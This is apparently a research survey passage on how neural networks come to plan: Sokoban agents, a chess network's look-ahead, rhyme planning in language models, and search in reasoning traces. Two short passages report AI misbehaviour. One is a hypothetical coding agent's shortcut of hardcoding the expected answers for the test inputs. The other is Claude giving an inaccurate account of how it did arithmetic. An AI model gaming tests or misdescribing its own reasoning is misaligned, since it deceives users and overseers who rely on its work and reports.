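Unlike the networks in the graph experiments, a network that learns a game from experience also has to learn what its actions do. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets inside a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Researchers often use the game to test planning, and a network trained on it is probably the best-understood planner that nobody designed.

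### An agent that behaves as if it plans

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained their agent on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.01 for every step. They used a model-free training method, and the network had no built-in search procedure or simulator.

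The network has a memory shaped like the board. Each of its three layers stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its eight neighbors. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, for nine updates in a row, and keeps its memory from one move to the next.

| Network | New levels solved after a billion training steps |
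|---|---|
| Recurrent agent with board-shaped memory | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network, no memory) | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 92% |
| I2A (built-in simulator for imagined moves) | 84% |
| Recurrent network without board-shaped memory | 74% |
| ATreeC (built-in tree search) | 57% |
| VIN (built-in route-value calculation) | 56% |

All the designs with built-in planning machinery did worse than a plain convolutional network.

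Guez and colleagues tested for planning by looking at the agent's behavior, rather than defining planning by its mechanism. They asked whether the agent would generalize to new layouts, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%. When they kept it from moving for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed in ten attempts.

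The researchers also varied the number of training levels. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse, even on those same levels. The researchers suggested that a large set of levels works as a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels helps the agent solve harder ones. Task diversity can therefore help a planner develop by making reward easier to find, as well as by making heuristics less useful.

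None of these tests rules out heuristics. A large set of local rules that needs several passes to reach an answer would also do better with more time.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a similar agent, which solved 97.3% of new levels, and looked for a plan in its memory. They guessed that the agent would store its plan as directions assigned to individual squares. For each square, they trained one probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, or that no box would leave it again. They trained another to predict the direction of the agent's next step onto the square.

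Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. In the middle layer, the box probe had an F1 score above 0.91 for every direction, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false positives. A probe given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three of the four directions. The researchers also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for those actions could read a layer's whole memory but did only slightly better than probes given just the board.

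The arrows form routes on the board from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a short but impossible route appears first and a longer one replaces it. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the arrows predicted its later actions steadily better.

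They then tested whether the arrows guide the agent. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally, the agent takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and its pattern for one direction at the start of the long route. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, while random patterns of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. In the published examples, the remaining arrows also changed to follow the long route, so the agent had apparently rebuilt its plan around the change.

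In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found much the same in their own copy of the agent at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. They made their changes on ordinary hard levels, where steering is more difficult. Changing the arrow under a box redirected the box in 49.3% of cases on average, and in 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions. The agent tended to resist pushes that would have trapped the box.

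### How the agent builds a route

The same group later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), and could read the plan without probes. The agent's three layers contain 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and identified 59 as path channels. In a box-right channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

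Suppose a target is two squares below and two squares to the right of a box, with open floor in between. The box can go down first or right first, and both routes are equally short. The agent chooses between them roughly as follows.

1. **Starting.** Filters that respond to boxes and targets place the first arrows. Some lead away from the box, both down and to the right, and others lead into the target.
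2. **Extending.** One filter copies a right arrow onto the next square to the right. A mirrored filter copies it to the left, which lets a route grow backward from the target. Weaker filters add turns, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The filters that extend a route also carry these negative numbers back along it, which erases a dead end and lets another route grow.
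4. **Choosing.** When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. The filters then spread the result along the rest of the route.
5. **Acting.** Other channels work out where the agent must stand to push the box and how it can get there. The agent takes the first step of that path.

A simplified calculation shows how a small lead decides the choice. By the end of training, a direction's connection to itself has an average weight of about 0.5, and its connection to a rival about −0.2. Leaving out everything else in the network, one round of competition gives

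$$a'_{\text{down}} = 0.5\,a_{\text{down}} - 0.2\,a_{\text{right}}, \qquad a'_{\text{right}} = 0.5\,a_{\text{right}} - 0.2\,a_{\text{down}}.$$

If the down arrow's activation starts at 1.0 and the right arrow's at 0.9, they become 0.32 and 0.25 after one round. After four rounds, the right arrow's activation is negative and the down arrow's is still positive. In the real network, other inputs keep the stronger activation from fading.

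Taufeeque and colleagues tested the main parts of this account. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not alone explain the difference. When they cut the connections between the down and right channels, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, the agent planned a route straight through the wall.

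The account was also useful for repairing the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. On zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, its routes faded before they met. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

The selection mechanism was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, and four more agents trained from different random weights developed similar path channels and filters. Search was evidently not hard for training to produce in this network, though it may be in general. One reason may be that the parts are useful separately. Even a short arrow next to a target helps the agent place a nearby box.

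### Whether the agent searches

The FAR.AI group has drawn conflicting conclusions about this agent. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. They had seen it replace one plan with another but had not found two plans present at once or a mechanism for choosing between them.

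They had also looked for a value attached to each plan. A probe with access to the whole memory could read the agent's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but the probe was probably only counting the squares the agent would step on. Probes on individual squares showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. The extra time the agent needed on a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

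In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reported two of the missing pieces: competing routes and a way of choosing between them. They also argued that the strength of the path channels works as a learned value function. On that basis, they called the agent a mesa-optimizer and said they had answered "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

This value function differs from the training reward, which in the FAR.AI version subtracts 0.1 for every step. The path channels do not record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because arrows spread at a limited speed and a short route connects first. To separate speed from length, the researchers gave the agent a half-built plan with two routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer route, whose arrows arrived more strongly, although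 the six extra squares reduced its reward by 0.6. When the researchers left three squares unfinished on the longer route and two on the shorter, the agent chose the shorter.

The two papers' findings about value differ less than their conclusions suggest. In 2024 the group looked for a number that summed up each plan. Neither that study nor the later one found such a number, but the later one found strengths on individual squares that together determine which route survives. These strengths are enough to select a route, and an ordinary path finder needs nothing more. The breadth-first maze agent never calculates a value for a route and prefers short routes only because it reaches their ends first, yet it counts as an optimizer under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues. By that standard the Sokoban agent also searches, since it builds alternative routes, rejects those that hit obstacles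 and keeps one that connects.

The case for an "explicitly represented" objective is weaker. Some channels mark the targets, but the preference among routes is spread across the filters and depends on how they interact over time. A researcher can describe the resulting behavior as "connect boxes to targets, favoring whichever route connects first and most strongly", but no single part of the network contains that criterion.

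The evidence also covers only part of the game. Much of the difficulty in Sokoban is deciding which box goes to which target and in what order. The researchers cannot yet explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason. In one level, it tries forever to put two boxes on the same target, a plan that a search over complete solutions would reject at once. So the agent seems to be a mesa-optimizer when it chooses a route for a box, but nobody has shown that it chooses among whole solutions this way.

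Kenton and colleagues proposed testing whether a system adapts when its actions have different consequences, and the agent's result on this test is also mixed. Bush and colleagues show levels in which walls appear or disappear during play and the agent changes its plan accordingly. But the agent's weights encode the rule that pushing right moves a box right. If someone reversed that rule, the agent would presumably keep planning with the old one.

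### What recurrence adds

Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favor mesa-optimizers because it lets a network continue an unfinished search at the next step. The Sokoban agent does use its memory this way, and even takes extra steps to keep planning, despite a penalty of 0.1 per step. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. During these circles, the accuracy of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, versus 0.60 at comparable moments in other levels.

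Forcing the agent to wait six steps before it acted removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained it with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it often stood still instead of circling. Training had evidently taught the agent to give itself more time to plan. The penalty for six steps is only 0.6, while finishing a level earns 10.

A network can form a plan without memory, though. The group also trained a ResNet, which carries nothing over from one move to the next. A probe predicted the ResNet's future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as for the recurrent agent. The plan improved from layer to layer within one forward pass but not between moves. The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, against 76.6% for the recurrent agent, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

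Prediction alone does not show that the ResNet used its plan. Bush and colleagues provide some evidence of such use in a different, 24-block ResNet, which they could steer very reliably by changing the arrows after its first block. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block and probes for the agent's own steps until about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how to get them there. The researchers call these results preliminary. Nobody has traced the ResNet's filters as closely as the recurrent agent's, so it is less clear whether the ResNet compares routes.

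Comparisons among recurrent designs suggest that reusing the same layers matters less than one might expect. Guez and colleagues tried running nine different layers once per move instead of three layers three times. The nine-layer version learned more slowly at first but ended up slightly better after both were trained on medium-difficulty levels (94% against 91.5%). A single layer run nine times did worse. Both alternatives still kept their memory between moves.

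Memory without a board-shaped layout was much less useful, and the network that used it gained nothing from extra computing time. In Sokoban, a push affects only nearby squares, so a filter that updates each square from its neighbors can easily learn the rule for extending a route. The match between the network's layout and the game may therefore have helped at least as much as recurrence to make planning easy to learn. Recurrence gave the planner more serial steps and a place to store its results.

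### Look-ahead in a chess network

A coauthor of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization suggested that AlphaZero's policy network might already search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a similar network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a network with tree search. They removed the tree search and studied how the network chooses a move in one forward pass. Without tree search, the network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

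The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

To test this, they altered each position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered position. In layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square lowered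 the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also traced how some of this information moves through the network. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Blocking this link, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as a knight or a rook, and seem to compute what that piece could do after the third move. A probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

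This is strong evidence that the network uses information about later moves in hard puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues examined only the winning line and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines, as the mechanistic definition requires.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the winning line as far as its seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal for that move was weak. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, and much less in other puzzles. A general search algorithm would not obviously need such distinctions, so the network may combine look-ahead with pattern recognition.

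Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it compares the two. But a network that scored each move by separate heuristics could behave the same way, because weakening the support for the highest-scoring move would leave the second-highest on top.

Sandmann and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read out the move preferences of Leela's network layer by layer. The ranking of moves keeps changing, and the network sometimes finds the solution to a puzzle partway through and then discards it. This suggests that the network keeps reassessing its candidate moves, which is part of search. If this is search, it is poor search, because a procedure that has worked out a forced win should keep it. The reversals could also come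 from later layers that generally favor safer moves.

Leela's training also limits what these results show about how planning arises. Jenner and colleagues note that this version learned to predict the output of a tree search run by an earlier version. Its training data therefore already contained the results of looking ahead, and the network received feedback on every position. This resembles the argument that a network may learn to optimize by predicting people, except that Leela predicted a search program. By contrast, the Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward alone.

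Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer in a similar way, to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess program that searches. Jenner and colleagues describe the result as similar to Leela's network in architecture and strength. "Without search" means that no search program runs alongside the network during play. Both networks are products of amortized optimization, but the transformer is strong enough that it might also use look-ahead internally, as Leela's network does.

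### From one network to how often planning arises

The Sokoban agent shows that model-free training can produce a network that builds and compares routes, even one with only 1.29 million parameters. The Sokoban and chess studies can't show what fraction of trained networks plan, because the researchers chose cases where they expected to find planning. In Sokoban, foresight prevents harmful mistakes, and the agent already behaved like a planner. In chess, Jenner and colleagues kept only one puzzle in 40, and the network may handle most ordinary positions with simpler rules.

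The four additional Sokoban agents show that one training recipe reliably produces planning, but they provide little evidence about other recipes. The evidence from a second game is weaker. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. They found little sign of a plan for the rest of the game, but they could predict which squares the agent would visit in its next 16 steps. The agent's plans may be shorter in this game because the ghosts make the distant future hard to predict, which would fit the argument that prediction errors limit the value of a long planning horizon.

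Failing to find a planner in a network is also weak evidence that it has none. In 2024 the FAR.AI group could not find competing plans in an agent, but it later described such plans in the same agent in detail. A network that seems to be a collection of heuristics might likewise contain plans that researchers don't yet know how to locate.

To measure how often planning arises, researchers would have to train many networks, changing one condition at a time, and look inside each one. Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels, the size of the network and its recurrence, but they compared only performance. Taufeeque and colleagues later developed an automatic method for finding path channels to check their four additional agents, which may make the internal comparison practical for agents of this design. Applying the method to agents trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels would test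 directly whether more varied training produces more planning.

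## Planning and heuristics found inside language models

A language model trained to predict the next token could improvise, choosing each word only when it reaches it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance and that representation influences every word leading up to it. Models can also write out a plan before they answer, but a plan that exists only in the activations is harder to find.

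### A rhyme chosen before the line

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model would write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

They broke the activations into features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features contributed to "rabbit". Several were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later made "rabbit" more likely as the last word.

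The researchers then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Earlier words in the line changed too. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write a comparison, which can lead naturally to an animal. Without them, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

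It is less clear how often this happens. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they studied, and their method may have missed some in the others.

### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning as requiring both effects. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word more than one token later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" even without that representation, so there is no backward planning.

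Five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were tested on sentences in which an earlier word depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the word after it is "accountant". All five models did well when the right article was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle two got some cases right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

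Inability to work out the later word didn't cause the smaller models' failures. In a similar task, where some dogs leave and one remains, models that could calculate the answer still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an". In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on "a". The mid-sized models therefore seem to have the mechanism, but it is often too weak to overcome their tendency to write the more common article.

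The planning features for "accountant" must promote "an" partly through other features that select the article. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. If the planning features promoted "an" only directly, because the two words go together, holding the other features fixed would not have weakened the effect. This meets their definition of planning, but the planning reaches only one word past the article and chooses between two forms.

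### Couplets in open models

The same Qwen-3 models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which they counted as forward planning.

To test for backward planning, one study removed the last word from a couplet's original second line and from the version the model wrote when steered toward a new rhyme. The model then completed both lines under the same steering. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the altered line had not prepared for that rhyme any better than the original. Tracing the features involved showed that the larger models begin the second line with little planning and, near its end, retrieve the sound they need from the end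 of the first line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations $h$ over 85 first lines with each rhyme and added the difference at a single token:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}).$$

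In one example, Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "night", it wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead.

Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model for a new last word. Even without the first line to rhyme with, the model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than it would by chance. When the second line had been written under steering, the model also favored the new rhyme. The words in the middle of the line had therefore helped set up the rhyme.

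The two tests give the model different information. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still has the first line and the steering, so it can find the rhyme whatever the middle of the line contains. A small contribution from the middle words would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues isolate that contribution, but they can't tell how early the preparation began, since "golden" alone might be enough to suggest "light". In Gemma 2 9B, they traced most of the steering's effect on word choice to two attention heads, which usually mattered toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night". The results suggest that these models prepare the last few words of a line more than the whole line.

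The results on the choice between "a" and "an" are also compatible. When Maar and colleagues steered models toward a different noun, that choice shifted in all 23 models. In a small model, a planned noun can have this influence but still be too weak to produce "an" reliably without steering.

### Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined where 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models represent rhyme information. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes one token later. This looked like evidence of a plan formed before the line began.

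They then tested whether the models use this information. They took pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model continued the "fright" version, they replaced its activations at one token, in every layer, with those from the "fear" version. The table gives the share of new lines that rhymed with the replacement word.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
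|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. In the other models, the token at the line break may just copy the rhyme information when it attends to the last word. A probe could read that copy, but later tokens would still get the information from the last word itself.

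These figures come from only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui also left the original word in place when they changed the line break, so they could have missed a copy that contributes a little alongside it.

Ma and Rui's result also weakens some of the evidence from steering. Replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" at the end of the first line is much like editing the prompt, and it would change the rhyme even if the model chose its rhyming word only when it reached the end of its own line. The changed rhyme therefore shows that the model uses the last word of the first line, but not that it has already chosen its own ending. Maar and colleagues' test with the first line deleted is better evidence of planning.

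Future words can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models for a series of random guesses at people's heights. Activations from eight tokens before each guess predicted it better as the series went on. Yan and colleagues interpret this as stronger planning, but they always took the model's most probable token, so the series may instead have become more regular.

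### A rhyme plan in a larger model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit.

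The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. At a high enough steering strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and in one case the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

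Descriptions produced this way can contain false details, so the change in the ending is better evidence than the wording of the description. The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 can hold a usable plan at the line break, as Haiku did. It covers only one couplet, so it can't show whether larger models plan more often.

### Arithmetic and Othello as bags of heuristics

In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a table of memorized answers. Different neurons respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer ends up with the highest total.

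In 2025 Anthropic described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the sum's last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The answer that best fits both is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it found the answer, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

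Such rules can be useful in many contexts. The rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, where the relevant sum was 1959 + 36 = 1995.

A similar dispute concerned networks that learn to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. As Ma and Rui recount, Li and colleagues found in 2022 that such a network represents the board, and Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that researchers could manipulate this representation. Others argued that the network works out the board with a patchwork of local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than the game's general rule for flipping discs. Both claims can be true, because the first is about what the network represents and the second is about how it computes that representation, but neither shows that the network plans.

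More recent work suggests that language models can also connect several steps internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a tool that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. The experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the copying, the tool showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. When the experimenters suppressed representations of this kind, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. These findings suggest that the earlier account of arithmetic is incomplete for tasks that need intermediate results, although a bag of heuristics might still carry out each step.

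### One future word or several futures

To plan by search, a language model would have to compare whole continuations by their outcomes. Every language model ranks candidates in a trivial sense, because it scores its whole vocabulary before writing each token.

The results of the experiments on "a" and "an" can be explained by the model representing a single future word, such as "accountant". The couplet written by Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to search because "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time. But "habit" may just have been the second-strongest association with the first line. Nobody has shown that the model works out a possible line for each word and compares them.

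The "green" experiment gives some reason to doubt that the model checks possible endings against the need to rhyme. If it kept checking them, it should have rejected "green", much as the Sokoban agent tended to resist injected pushes that would trap a box. Instead it wrote a line leading to "green". But the injection may have been strong enough to override a check, or the model may compare endings only before the point where the researchers intervened.

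Sonnet 4.5 holds ranked candidates for an answer. When the experimenters asked it to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" ranked high in its activations just before it answered. Across many categories, the order of the candidates in its activations largely matched their order in its output probabilities. Swapping the representation of soccer for that of rugby changed the answer to "rugby". But naming a sport doesn't require evaluating consequences, so this is evidence that the model represents several candidate answers, not that it considers what would follow from each.

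Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested whether small transformers represent whole alternative routes. They trained the networks to find paths in graphs that contained two correct routes and a decoy. For graphs that a network solved, they measured how much information its activations carried, before it produced any output, about the correct route it did not take. On short routes, ordinary networks carried 7.6 times as much information about that route as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was 1.45.

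The most direct evidence that networks represent several possible futures comes from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, but they studied networks trained on graphs, not ordinary text. They also made no causal interventions, so the networks may not use the information. Both routes were equally acceptable, so comparing them had no benefit. A network that records which nodes can reach the goal, as Saparov's networks did, would contain information about both routes without choosing the better one.

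### Which training conditions favor planning

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn, so a model first improves its predictions in simpler ways. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on a model to plan. It supplies the correct earlier words, as in Frydenlund's star graphs, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A model trained with reinforcement learning does have to, so Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan there.

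Maar and colleagues found that models further trained to follow instructions scored higher on their planning measures than the original versions. This fits the idea that later training encourages planning, but the same models also rhymed better, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

How much a network plans ahead also seems to depend on the task. In Ustaomeroglu's experiments, networks trained on an artificial grammar carried much less information about later tokens than about the next one. Networks trained to find paths carried substantial information about later nodes, and on short routes they carried more about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if working backward from the goal. Training them to predict several tokens at once, which one might expect to encourage planning, made no consistent difference.

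## Search carried out in reasoning traces, tools and scaffolds

A language model can also search by writing down candidates, testing them and reading the results, so no single forward pass has to compare the candidates. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. A scaffold is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory.

### Fixing a program by trial and error

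Suppose a function should return the median of a list but instead returns the value in the middle position. For the list 3, 1, 2, it returns 1 instead of 2. For 4, 1, 3, 2, it returns the second of the two middle values, 3, instead of 2.5. A coding agent receives the function, these two cases as tests, and an instruction to make the tests pass.

1. It changes the function to sort the list first. The first test now passes, but the second still returns 3.
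2. It changes the function to average the middle value with the one before it. The second test passes, but the first now returns 1.5, so the agent undoes the change.
3. It takes the average only when the list has an even length. Both tests pass and the agent stops.

The agent generated three candidate patches, evaluated each one and kept the best, so the whole system is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Each forward pass only chose the next token, though, and a heuristic such as "sort before taking a median" could have produced each patch. The loop also added serial depth, because later patches depended on earlier test results, which the model read as input.

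Without tools, a model can run the same loop in its reasoning trace by working through both lists. It then has to do the evaluation itself, and can get it wrong.

A fourth patch would also have passed by checking whether the input is one of the two test lists and, if so, returning the expected answer. Training affects whether an agent proposes this shortcut and whether it rejects it.

### How DeepSeek-R1 came to check its work

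*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published in *Nature*, showed that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of trace without examples of it. The company started with a base model, trained to predict text, and gave it math, coding and logic questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded correct answers and a required format, but the reward did not specify how to reason.

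Training then compared each response's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the format reward is the same for all, each right response scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. If responses that catch a mistake are right more often, training also makes checking more common, although checking earns no direct reward. If all 16 answers are wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question, so sparse reward works here only because the base model sometimes succeeds.

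The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its responses grew steadily longer. Partway through one equation it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold during training.

Longer responses would contain more of these words anyway, and the list also includes "but" and "however". The word "wait" became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length, and both response length and performance jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain some of the apparent discovery.

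*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning would teach backtracking. A model that explores on its own sometimes follows a poor branch, so it gets feedback on how to leave one. The paper also proves that a base model can learn to backtrack efficiently by imitating the traces of a model trained this way.

### Whether training created the search

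Much of the 2026 evidence suggests that base models already had the necessary skills. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 categories by kind of reasoning step. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's activations that makes it take that kind of step. As the base model wrote, they used the trained model's activations to decide which direction to add and when. With four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the improvement on math problems, though it steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. With four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, it recovered 11%. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly taught the models when to use existing skills, while imitation added new ones.

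Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, made smaller changes to a 4-billion-parameter base model and measured its accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at certain points | 4.5% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever their top choices differ | 18.4% |
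| Model trained with reinforcement learning | 19.3% |

The fourth method borrowed only about 4% of its tokens, and most of the changes Zhang and colleagues examined involved ordinary words. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" made it perform worse, so the word itself does not help. Counting reflective words is therefore a poor way to measure search.

The base model also catches up when it gets more attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.6% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 61.4%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 easier problems that a small model got right only after training. That model's base version solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

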